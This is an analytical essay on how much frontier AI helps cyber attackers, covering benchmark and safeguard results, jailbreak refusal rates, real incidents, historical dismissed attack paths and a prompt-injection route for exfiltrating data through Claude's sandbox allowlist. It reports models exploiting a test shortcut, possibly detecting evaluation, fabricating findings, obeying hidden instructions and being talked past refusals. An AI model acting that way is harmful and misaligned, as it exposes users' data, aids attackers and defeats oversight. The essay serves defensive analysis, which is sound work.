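Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack takes 300 hours to find and exploit a flaw, 60 to study the target and 40 to move around inside without being noticed. Cutting the time spent studying the target by 90 per cent reduces the total from 400 hours to 346, while cutting the time spent finding and exploiting the flaw by the same proportion reduces it to 130. The other two tasks would then take up 100 of those 130 hours, so even an instant exploit would save only another 30.

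Irregular's shorter tests suggest that AI may be improving faster at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than at evading defences. Astra succeeded in every attempt at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading defences, Astra scored 52 per cent and Sol 51 per cent, about the same as GPT-5.5 in the spring. If this pattern holds outside the tests, spending on detecting intruders will lose less of its value than spending on making exploits laborious to write.

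AI's weak point used to be exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from around the start of 2025, on 50 challenges, allowing only 30 commands for each. It solved 11, and did much better at staying hidden (40 per cent) than at exploiting vulnerabilities (about 6 per cent). The earlier and later tests differ too much to compare directly, but a defence plan that relied on AI being weak at exploitation would have been out of date within 18 months.

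A framework like this would give less weight to OpenAI's zero-day results than the Critical threshold does. Many attackers never need a zero-day because phishing or an old unpatched flaw gets them in. For such attacks, Astra's advance in exploit writing may matter less than its lower cost. Irregular estimated that each success with Astra cost about a third as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol at the same price per token.

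### With the safeguards on

OpenAI's benchmark results for Astra come from Daybreak Blue, a version with looser restrictions for vetted security teams. When OpenAI tested requests to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4 per cent with the standard safeguards that ordinary users get and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks of the kind that authorised testers carry out, it completed 7.4 per cent and 76.9 per cent respectively.

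With standard safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5 per cent of the exploit requests. Astra, the more capable model, was slightly less useful to an unvetted person who simply asked for an exploit. A rating based on capability can't reflect this difference. How much Astra helps an attacker depends heavily on whether the attacker can get around the safeguards or obtain vetted access.

Attackers use jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model do what it would normally refuse. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had designed the prompts to beat earlier models, so the comparison favours Astra. If each prompt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, someone who tried ten would succeed at least once about 59 per cent of the time.

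That calculation covers only the model's refusals. In the released product, separate classifiers also check what the model is about to produce, and OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that keep trying. Four outside companies tested the combined system and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's automated search found new techniques that got help with exploit development, and the company then added protections against them. Part of that search used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a high-end chip, and it had access to the model's private reasoning, which outsiders don't have.

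In Carlini and colleagues' terms, these safeguards are a tedious defence, not a hard barrier. OpenAI expects that some widely reusable jailbreaks will always exist and aims to make them slow and expensive to find. It also recognises that an attacker can split a harmful project across several accounts, into requests that would not individually justify a refusal.

Safeguards also have to cover the risk that the model itself breaks into something without permission, with no human attacker involved. OpenAI tested this by giving models very hard exploit tasks in which the surrounding security systems offered a shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried the shortcut in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI later added to the system card that a model with no failures in such tests may still be unreliable elsewhere, partly because models may detect that they are being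 tested.

### What attackers and defenders have already

Uplift also depends on what the attacker would otherwise use. OpenAI's framework compares an attacker using the model with one who has tools from around 2021 and no frontier AI. That baseline is sensible for deciding whether AI in general creates a danger, but it overstates what one more model adds in late 2026. Astra solved 38 per cent of FrontierCyber's challenges. An attacker who already had unrestricted use of GPT-5.6 Sol would gain 23 percentage points on that benchmark and one percentage point on Irregular's evasion tests.

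Few attackers have unrestricted use of the best closed models, but the alternatives are improving. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI expects that advanced cyber abilities won't stay within a few American companies for long. In April, Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Readies Rollout of New Cyber Model as Industry Shifts to Defense* (2026) reported Wendi Whitmore of Palo Alto Networks warning that open-source models would match the new restricted ones within weeks. That was too pessimistic about exploits, since the open-weight Kimi K3 was still well behind at writing them in July.

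Consistent with this evidence, Fort, the founder of AISLE, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that restricting a model makes more sense as a way to prevent new exploits than as a way to prevent bug finding. Widely available models can already find many bugs, so withholding another one hurts defenders more than it hurts attackers.

Defenders can use the same abilities. After OpenAI's expert-supervised tests, Astra wrote reports and patches for the flaws it had found, and OpenAI passed the findings to the software's maintainers. But each patch protects only those who install it, and organisations with the staff to act on the findings benefit first, even though everyone who runs the software is exposed to harm.

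OpenAI tries to favour defenders by vetting who gets access. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which includes Daybreak Blue, has several levels, with stricter controls on more powerful abilities. A small group of testers received Astra's advanced functions first. Individuals who want Daybreak Blue must turn on stronger account security, because anyone who steals a trusted account also gets its privileges. Even Daybreak Blue has limits, and with this access Astra fully completed only 3.5 per cent of a wider set of advanced cyber requests.

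The Frontier Model Forum lists several weaknesses of such programmes: applicants can forge credentials, people change jobs, and a legitimate company may employ a criminal. Checking everyone by hand also gets harder as a programme grows. If a company approved 10,000 accounts and one in a thousand belonged to an attacker, ten attackers would have a model that completes nine in ten requests for an exploit, although the company could still monitor and ban them.

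Stricter checks would reduce that number but would also shut out small organisations that can't produce the paperwork, and these often have the weakest defences. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to reach smaller operators of critical infrastructure through intermediaries. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes Patch the Planet, a project OpenAI helps fund that supports open-source maintainers in dealing with the vulnerabilities AI tools find. A volunteer who maintains a widely used library may benefit more from that support than from access to Astra, because finding more flaws is of little use to someone who hasn't had time to fix the known ones.

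## Attacks on real organisations in which AI was used

OpenAI and Irregular test models against targets they have chosen. Records of attacks on real organisations add evidence about what criminals and spies use AI for and how well it works. The models used in these attacks are usually weaker than Astra. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and none of the cyber attackers in it used Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable.

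Incident records still lack a comparison without AI, and even knowing AI's average effect would solve only part of this problem. Suppose attackers succeed with probability p₀ without AI and p₁ with it, and AI never spoils an attack that would otherwise have worked. The share of successful AI-assisted attacks that depended on AI is then

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

In the invented burglary, AI raised the chance of success from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent, so two thirds of the successful break-ins would have failed without it. Someone investigating one of them still couldn't tell whether it would have succeeded anyway.

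The records are also a skewed sample. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that every operation it documents was discovered through the attackers' mistakes or an AI company's monitoring of its models, and none through the victims' own defences. A careful attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer would probably leave no such record.

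### The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025, attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

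The attackers built a framework that gave tasks to several copies of Claude Code, an agent tool. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, tested stolen credentials and sorted stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack. Anthropic estimated from the speed, number and pattern of the requests that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

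That percentage depends on what counts as work. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the result. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. People therefore contributed about 3 to 5 per cent of the time in these examples. None of these figures seems to include the time spent building the framework, which Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called the hardest part of the system in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

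Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For instance, it reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised Anthropic for not publishing indicators of compromise, the traces that other organisations can search for in their own systems. Without them, outsiders couldn't check the account or use it to find further victims. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with organisations that have information-sharing agreements with it.

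Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked for a comparison with standard tools, pointing out that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had really accelerated and which those tools could have done just as well. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity, was more doubtful, arguing in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, thought the attacks themselves were trivial but that it was new, and alarming, for AI to do most of the coordination.

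Klein told CyberScoop that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, which is the closest anyone came to giving a comparison. His estimate is consistent with Anthropic's percentage, because people who do only 10 to 20 per cent of the work can in principle handle five to ten times as much. The real gain was probably smaller, since the attackers also had to build the framework and check Claude's output. Both figures come from Anthropic, so they don't independently confirm each other.

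The campaign may also be unusual. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose a closely monitored American model when it could build its own, and suggested that the group wanted attention. If she is right, the campaign is weak evidence of how such groups act when they want to stay hidden.

### The breach of nine Mexican government bodies

The evidence is better for a series of intrusions in Mexico between December 2025 and February 2026, because the attacker left the logs exposed. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found the logs while looking for signs of active attacks online, and published a summary in February and a technical report in April. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) lists the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, several state governments, Mexico City's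 civil registry and Monterrey's water utility among the victims.

Check Point Research describes a single operator whose 1,088 prompts over 34 sessions led Claude to run 5,317 commands, about five per prompt. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* refers instead to a small group, and reports Gambit's finding that Claude generated and ran about 75 per cent of the remote hacking activity. The attacker also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse data from 305 internal servers, then fed the resulting 2,597 reports back to Claude.

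Claude refused at first. When the attacker claimed to be doing authorised testing but asked it to hide the traces, Claude replied that legitimate testers document what they do. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, live attacks began 40 minutes after the first refusal. Claude kept refusing some requests throughout the campaign, so its safeguards slowed the attacker but didn't stop the attack.

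The attacker almost certainly used AI. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts. OpenAI also banned accounts, although it told Claims Journal that its models had refused the attempts that broke its rules. OpenAI's statement doesn't necessarily contradict Gambit's claims, because a request to summarise a stolen document can look much like ordinary office work.

The extent of the theft is less certain. Gambit counted 195 million taxpayer records, more than Mexico's population of about 130 million, so the figure can't be a count of living people. The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, the state of Jalisco denied a breach, and SC Media reported that the tax authority had dismissed the claim. An organisation can easily miss an intrusion, so these denials are fairly weak evidence. But Gambit had an obvious interest in a dramatic story, since it announced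 $61 million in funding on the day it published its summary.

A second company, the industrial security specialist Dragos, examined part of the material. Its report *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 files from the attack on the water utility, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. The techniques were well known, but Dragos estimated that AI had cut the time to develop the tools from days or weeks to hours.

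The attacker had shown no prior interest in industrial equipment and no real knowledge of it. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude identified a server as a valuable target and a possible way into the systems that run the water supply. It then tried to log in with many passwords, but all of them failed. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached the control systems.

Dragos still calls this a "viable access pathway", but it wasn't feasible for this attacker, who couldn't get past the login. The failure isn't very reassuring, because the path might have worked if the utility had chosen a weaker password. Claude mainly helped by pointing out a target that the attacker would probably have overlooked, so a company can't count on attackers not knowing what its equipment does.

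### What attackers asked Claude to do

Individually reported cases tend to be the dramatic ones. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader picture. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. It leaves out banned accounts that had too little detail to classify what the user had done.

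Most users wanted help with preparation. About 67 per cent used Claude to develop malware, and 65 per cent used it to make files harder to detect or analyse. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, used it for lateral movement, the step from one machine to others inside a victim's network. The espionage and Mexican cases are therefore not typical of how attackers used Claude, although requests for help inside networks became somewhat more common during the year.

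Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5 per cent in the first half of the year to 56.1 per cent in the second, though the researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase.

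Guru and colleagues claim that the usual ways of judging an attacker predict this score poorly. Technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. In a straight-line relationship, these account for only about 8 and 7 per cent of the variation. Whether people used a chat window, a coding agent or direct access for programs made no significant difference. The researchers found that lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk user. Those who used Claude for it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall.

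These results are hard to compare because they use different statistics. So few accounts involved lateral movement that its correlation with the score would exceed 0.28 only if the scores' standard deviation was below about 9 points. Lateral movement may be a good warning sign for a few accounts but a worse predictor than skill across the whole group.

Anthropic also devised the score itself. Someone who uses Claude for lateral movement is usually already inside a victim's network, and investigators are likely to score them higher for potential harm. Part of the link may therefore come from how Anthropic calculates the score. To test the claim properly, researchers would need an independent measure of damage, such as victims' losses.

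Guru and colleagues expect the software that attackers build around a model to become a better guide to risk than the techniques they use. The espionage group received the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users did. It stood out because its framework let Claude carry out many steps in a row, and ATT&CK has no category for that. This explanation is plausible but relies heavily on a single case.

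CSIS disagrees about who benefits, citing the security company CrowdStrike's view that moderately resourced groups gain most because they know enough to check AI's output but used to lack the staff to work at scale. Less skilled attackers often can't recognise errors in the code AI gives them. RAND's trial gave limited evidence that novices gain most, while its follow-up suggested that agents might make checking less important. The banned accounts can't settle the disagreement, since nobody knows what their owners could have done without Claude.

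### Familiar techniques and new flaws

Verizon, the US telecommunications company, used much of the same data in its 2026 report on data breaches. TechTarget reports that less than 2.5 per cent of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. Attackers mostly used AI to carry out familiar techniques faster and more often, so existing defences should still help.

Mintz's *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that about 31 per cent of the breaches Verizon analysed began with an exploited software vulnerability, making this the most common way in for the first time. That figure covers all breaches, with or without AI, so it does not show that AI caused the change. AI may have contributed, but so might slow patching.

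ATT&CK's categories are broad, so an exploit for a zero-day can fall under the same heading as one for a ten-year-old flaw. In its September report, Anthropic concluded that none of the attacks depended on an entirely novel technique, but one attacker, a French-speaking hacktivist, exploited a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress on at least four sites.

The same report describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who had Claude search for flaws in network and security products around the clock. In one month, part of this effort produced more than a dozen possible zero-days. The group tried to exploit the same kinds of products at several government organisations, but Anthropic doesn't report that those attempts succeeded. Attackers were already using models weaker than Mythos Preview to look for zero-days, although ordinary attacks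 still dominate the records. Earlier in 2026, CSIS had called fears about AI-powered zero-days "misplaced" because it considered ordinary attacks the more urgent problem.

AI also helps attackers avoid detection. Anthropic reports that a Russian espionage group used agents to check whether security products recognised its malware and to modify any malware that was detected. Irregular found little recent improvement in models' ability to evade defences in its tests. But an attacker who tests malware privately can fail many times without alerting a victim. Defences that recognise particular files will therefore probably become less effective faster than those that look for suspicious behaviour inside a network.

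### AI used, AI necessary and AI decisive

The phrase "AI attack" can mean that AI was used, necessary or decisive. AI was *used* if it did any of the work. It was *necessary* if nobody could have carried out the attack without it, even with more people or ordinary software. It was *decisive* if the actual attackers, with the skill, time and money they had, would have failed or achieved far less without it. Uplift concerns only whether AI was decisive. AI can be decisive without being necessary, as when a lone attacker depends on it for work that a larger team could have done without it.

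Statistics usually count how often attackers use AI. CSIS cites CrowdStrike's finding that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89 per cent from 2024 to 2025. That number would rise if existing attackers started using AI, even if the total number of attacks stayed the same.

In the October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the attackers hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive quoted by The Jerusalem Post, argued that the other steps needed no AI. If so, the theft is weak evidence of how much AI helps attackers. The tool was useful to them because of what it could access, so limiting its permissions would have been a relevant defence whatever model it ran on. Anthropic describes other criminals who also target victims' AI systems, stealing access keys for AI services and running their attacks at the victims' expense.

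British officials have confirmed very little about AI's role in the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026. The department confirmed that the attack was deliberate, according to ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham then told a parliamentary committee that it was AI-enabled, as reported in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026). Downing Street said more cautiously that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools. Speed alone would be weak evidence, since ordinary scripts are fast too. The government has not disclosed what the AI did or which agency made the assessment.

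| Case | Did attackers use AI? | Was AI necessary? | Was AI decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Yes, according to Anthropic | Probably not | Unclear |
| Mexican government bodies, 2025–26 | Yes, according to recovered logs and Anthropic | Probably not | Probably for the scale, unclear for each break-in |
| French-speaking hacktivist, 2026 | Yes, according to Anthropic | Probably not | Probably for the scale |
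| Binance, 2026 | Yes, by hijacking the victim's tool | Not for the other steps, according to Segal | Unknown |
| UK benefits department, 2026 | Yes, according to the Prime Minister | Unknown | Unknown |

The espionage campaign and the Mexican breach differ in the last column because of who the attackers were. A state can usually find ten skilled people, so AI may have saved the espionage group money without changing what it could achieve. One person can't easily find that much help. The Mexican operator attacked nine government bodies in about ten weeks, and the hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and built a large searchable database of stolen personal information. Both might have broken into a few of these organisations without AI, but it seems unlikely that either could have handled so many. This is a judgement, because nobody has measured what either could do without AI.

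How much of an attack AI carries out is also a poor guide to how much harm the attack does. Anthropic found that people had directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions in its September report, and CSIS concluded that the operator in the Mexican case had also directed every stage.

Anthropic expects attackers to go after more marginal targets as their costs fall. Defenders may therefore need to reassess paths they once dismissed as too much trouble for a small reward, even if nothing in the system has changed. They can miss these paths if they ask only whether AI makes new attacks possible.

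## Attack paths judged impractical and later shown to work

Defenders were dismissing workable attack paths long before AI made attacks cheaper. Later accounts tend to exaggerate these dismissals, and can turn a week of doubt into years of denial. What the doubters wrote at the time is often more careful. In the famous case of Rowhammer, there is no clear record of anyone dismissing the attack.

### Heartbleed and the private key

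In April 2014, the developers of OpenSSL, a code library that many websites use to encrypt traffic, revealed a bug known as Heartbleed. It let anyone read up to 64 kilobytes of a vulnerable server's working memory at a time, which could include other people's passwords. In the worst case, attackers might also find the server's private key, the secret a website uses to prove that it is genuine. They could then impersonate the site even after its owner had installed the patch.

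Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many other companies' websites, had early warning of the bug and spent much of the next 12 days trying to steal a key this way, without success. On 11 April, Cloudflare's *Answering the Critical Question* (2014) described key theft from most servers running NGINX, a common web server program, as "at least extremely hard and, likely, impossible".

Cloudflare judged stealing the key impractical because the bug exposed only memory after the attacker's incoming message, and NGINX loads its key at start-up, which places the key near the beginning of memory. Cloudflare logged where each message landed and never saw one placed before the key. It also searched gigabytes of leaked data without finding a key.

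Cloudflare's post also said that the company's own failure to steal the key didn't prove the theft impossible. Cloudflare set up a deliberately vulnerable website and invited the public to steal its key. About nine hours later, two people had succeeded. Fedor Indutny, a software engineer, had sent 2.5 million requests, and Ilkka Mattila of Finland's national cyber security centre had sent about 100,000. Cloudflare then added a note to the top of its post admitting it had been wrong.

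The argument about memory was mostly right. *Heartbleed and RSA private keys*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that several stored parts of the key never leaked, but one of its two secret primes did. One prime is enough, because dividing the public product of the two by it gives the other. In a follow-up post, Cloudflare explained that the software left temporary copies of such numbers in the exposed part of memory, more often on busy servers. Cloudflare had tested a quiet server on a local machine, while the challenge site had a lot of traffic.

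Even a test on a busy server could have missed the leak. If each response has a chance p of containing part of the key, the chance of finding nothing in n responses is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

p ≈ 3/n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. It gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures and no successes. Cloudflare didn't publish its number of responses, but suppose it searched five gigabytes, or about 75,000 responses of the maximum size. The true rate could then have been as high as 1 in 25,000, and someone sending 2.5 million requests would have found about 100 useful responses. A defender's failed test is reassuring only if it involved at least roughly as many tries as an attacker could make.

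The mistake did Cloudflare little harm, because it had already started replacing its keys in case it was wrong. It sped this up after the challenge, and Cloudflare's *Heartbleed revisited* reports that it revoked and reissued more than 100,000 certificates, the public documents used to verify a website's key. A company that kept its old keys because of the original post would have been worse off.

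### One byte in the GNU C library

Most Linux programs rely on the GNU C library, or glibc. On 13 July 2014, Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero, Google's team for finding serious vulnerabilities, reported in *glibc locale issues* (Ormandy, 2014) that a glibc function reserved one byte too little memory and so wrote a single zero byte past the end. He soon added that he suspected this bug was exploitable.

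The stray byte landed in glibc's records of which memory is in use, and glibc checks those records for corruption. On 21 July, Florian Weimer of Red Hat's product security team asked Ormandy how likely an exploit was, since the checks "should catch that these days". Ormandy answered within hours that an exploit was "quite definitely possible".

Weimer repeated his doubt on 29 July, in a discussion archived on Patchwork (2014), which collects proposed code changes. His assessment was "not exploitable", but he added that he was unsure because Ormandy disagreed and was usually right. Ormandy replied that attackers had overcome such checks in similar cases. Weimer then realised that he had forgotten about 32-bit systems and agreed that the attack could work on them. The same day, he publicly asked for a CVE number, the standard identifier for a published vulnerability.

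The best-documented doubt therefore lasted eight days, and an argument ended it almost four weeks before anyone published an exploit. By 14 August, Ormandy thought everyone was convinced. Yet when he announced the exploit's release on 25 August, he wrote that people had "largely dismissed" the issue and downgraded its severity. Both statements could be true if the glibc developers had accepted that the risk was real and others hadn't. Evans (2014), a colleague who worked on the exploit, also says people were sceptical at first because of glibc's checks.

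Despite the checks, the exploit gave an ordinary user account full control of a computer running the 32-bit version of Fedora 20, a Linux system. It failed about one time in eight, but an attacker could run it again a few seconds later. Evans chose the 32-bit version because it was easier to attack. On Ubuntu, another Linux system, the length of a folder name happened to make the same overflow harmless, although Evans had not explored every way around that.

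The main effect of the August demonstration was probably to make the repair more urgent. Red Hat's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2014-5119 glibc* (McAllister, 2014), begins on 14 July. Red Hat released its first fixes on 29 August, 46 days later but only about four days after the exploit. The developers fixed the flaw by removing the faulty feature, which had not worked for more than ten years.

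Evans argued that debating exploitability takes time that people could spend shipping fixes. That argument was clearly right here, because removing a broken feature barely affects users. It is less convincing when a repair is expensive or could break a working system, and a company with thousands of reports still has to decide which to fix first.

Someone had reported the same bug in 2005, nine years before the eight days of doubt, but neither that person nor anyone who read the report commented on its possible security implications. An attacker who noticed the report would have had those nine years to use the flaw.

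### Rowhammer, a fault in memory chips

Computer memory stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. As manufacturers packed cells closer together, a program could disturb neighbouring rows by reading one row very often, and so change bits it had no permission to write. SecurityWeek's *"Rowhammer" Flaw in DRAM Allows Privilege Escalation* reports that people had known about the fault since at least 2012.

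In June 2014, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel reported a fault in more than 80 per cent of the memory modules they tested from the three major manufacturers. They showed that a program without special permissions could use it to change bits on real computers, and suggested that someone could turn this into an attack. Mutlu, one of the researchers, looks back on the work in *Retrospective* (2023).

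Seaborn and Dullien (2015) did so nine months later, in a guest post for Project Zero. One exploit escaped from Native Client, a Google sandbox that checks a program's code before running it. The check relied on the code staying the same afterwards, and a changed bit broke that assumption. The other exploit let an ordinary Linux program read and change all of the computer's memory, despite the barriers that normally separate programs.

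Nobody seems to have written that such attacks were impossible. Seaborn and Dullien say only that manufacturers may have seen the fault as a reliability problem and assumed it was too difficult to exploit. Manufacturers clearly knew about the fault, because a new memory standard already included countermeasures. But apart from the 2014 paper, none of the public material Seaborn and Dullien had found discussed security. One conference had rejected that paper in 2013, and two of the six reviewers at the next voted against it. Mutlu doesn't give their reasons, which may have had nothing to do with whether an attack was practical.

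Quite possibly, nobody ever judged the attack path, because an organisation that treats a fault as a reliability problem may never show it to a security specialist. The relevant knowledge existed elsewhere. Seaborn and Dullien cite a 2003 paper that had already described using random memory errors to escape from a Java virtual machine, another kind of restricted environment.

Their work also shows how easily a tester can wrongly conclude that such a problem is fixed. On one laptop, they could change a bit in less than five minutes. They then updated the laptop's built-in software and at first thought this had solved the problem, but when they tested it again, some bits changed after almost 40 minutes. The update had probably made the computer refresh its memory more often, which slowed the attack without stopping it. About half of the 29 laptops they tested showed the fault, but they warned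 that a laptop that passed their test might still be vulnerable.

Manufacturers later made a clearer error when, according to Mutlu, they claimed that their next generation of chips, DDR4, was free of Rowhammer. His group refuted this in 2020 and then found ways around the protections in every chip it tested. Mutlu has a stake in this account, but the industry responded by reorganising its working group on the problem and publishing two papers on countermeasures. As of 2023, he knew of no solution that was both efficient and completely secure.

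### A permitted destination in Claude's sandbox

To keep data from reaching strangers, the sandbox in which Claude runs code could by default contact only a short list of approved internet addresses. In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger noticed that the list included Anthropic's own API, which also stores files for customers. An attacker could hide instructions in a document, and if Claude followed them, it could send the user's private data through this approved address to the attacker's Anthropic account.

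In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger says he reported the path on 25 October through the service that handles Anthropic's vulnerability reports. An hour later, he learned that the report had been closed as "explicitly out of scope" because it concerned model safety. This decided which team or process should deal with the problem, and nobody claimed the attack wouldn't work. Anthropic's documentation already warned that someone could trick Claude into sending data to outsiders, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did anything unexpected.

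Anthropic reversed the decision on 30 October, telling Rehberger that such vulnerabilities were in scope and that there had been a mistake in the process. SecurityWeek reports that the reversal came after he published his findings. The original decision had stood for five days, and reversing it did not close the attack path.

In January 2026, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for people without technical training that works with files on their computers. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated a similar attack on it that didn't require the user to approve anything. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* says that Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's vulnerability but not fixed it. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, linked to the demonstration on 14 January, 81 days after Rehberger's report.

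The other defence was Claude's judgement, which sometimes worked. Rehberger's attack succeeded on his first try, but Claude refused his later attempts until he found a way around the refusals. PromptArmor's main demonstration used Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, but its attack also worked on Opus 4.5, which was supposed to be harder to trick. For the later Opus 4.7, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that hidden instructions succeeded in about 0.1 per cent of single attempts on one benchmark, and in 5 to 6 per cent of cases after 100 attempts. An attacker who can try many documents on many users would therefore still succeed against some users.

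Refusals help even less when the instructions seem to come from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a malicious request. Claude sent out secret credentials in 24 of the 25 times Anthropic repeated the request. Anthropic concluded that only limits on Claude's network and file access would have stopped the attack.

Two days after PromptArmor's demonstration, Apostol reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (2026) that Anthropic planned to change Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic responded more fully in its article on containment, which Willison (2026) described on 30 May as just published. The article included the Cowork attack among the risks the company had missed: "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated."

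Anthropic had thought of the list of approved addresses as a filter on where Claude could send data. It now recommends treating each approved address as permission to use every function available there. To fix the problem, it added a check inside the virtual machine that rejects requests to Anthropic's service unless they carry the session's own credentials. The failure was in a component Anthropic had built itself, not in the widely used isolation software. As with the FreeBSD protection that did not cover the vulnerable function, a defence existed but did not cover the step the attack relied on.

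The fix closes the path that PromptArmor used. Rehberger had also warned that other addresses on the default list might allow similar attacks, and a check on Anthropic's own service wouldn't stop those.

### The dismissals nobody writes about

Four memorable cases can't tell defenders how often dismissals are wrong. People write about a dismissal when it fails, and there is little reason to publish an article saying that an attack still doesn't work. Suppose a share w of all dismissals are wrong, and that people write about a share a of the wrong ones and a share b of the correct ones. The share of wrong dismissals in the published record is then

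wa / (wa + (1−w)b).

Suppose experts dismiss 10,000 attack paths as impractical and are wrong about 1 per cent of them. If people write up one in five of the mistakes and one in 10,000 of the correct dismissals, the record will contain about 20 mistakes and one correct dismissal. Someone who learned from that record would think that experts are wrong 95 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 1 per cent.

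Known exploitation suggests that many flaws never matter much in practice. More than 318,000 vulnerabilities have been published, according to *Empirical Security Releases EPSS V5*, a press release in Folsom Local News. Empirical Security, which forecasts exploitation, has trained its models on just over 19,000 that attackers are known to have exploited, or about 6 per cent of the published total.

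This supports dismissing an attack path as unlikely to be used, but not as impossible. Attackers need only a few good exploits and can ignore thousands of other flaws that would also have worked. Most of the flaws in the *ExploitGym* tests, for instance, were probably exploitable with standard defences turned off. If AI makes exploits much cheaper to produce, attackers could use a larger share of the exploitable flaws.

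Published cases can also undercount wrong dismissals, because a mistake goes unrecorded if nobody tests the path again or if an attacker uses it without being noticed. An expert review that finds no route, such as the one of AISI's Zero Energy network, doesn't prove that none exists. With biases in both directions, the true error rate could be higher or lower than the published cases suggest.

A company could estimate how often it wrongly dismisses attack paths by recording every dismissal and retesting a random sample. If it retested 60 dismissals and all of them held up, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 5 per cent. The real rate could still be higher, because the second test might miss the same things as the first. Even so, a rough estimate for the company's own reviewers would be more useful than a collection of famous mistakes.

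### How well ratings predict exploitation

Most organisations can't test every reported flaw, so they use published ratings to decide what to fix first. The common ones measure different things:

| Rating | What it provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | A severity score from 0 to 10 | The chance that anyone will exploit the flaw |
| EPSS | The probability of exploitation somewhere in the next 30 days | Whether an attack would work on a particular system |
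| Microsoft's Exploitability Index | Microsoft's judgement of how likely exploitation is | Other companies' products |
| CISA's list | Flaws that attackers are known to have exploited | Exploitation that CISA has not confirmed |

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the best-known system for scoring vulnerabilities. *Ties at the Top* (2026) explains that its base score describes properties of the flaw itself. Different assessors sometimes score the same flaw differently. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) reports that studies have found CVSS not very effective for deciding what to fix first, because it doesn't reflect the risk of exploitation in practice. This is partly a criticism of how people use the score, since CVSS was designed to measure severity.

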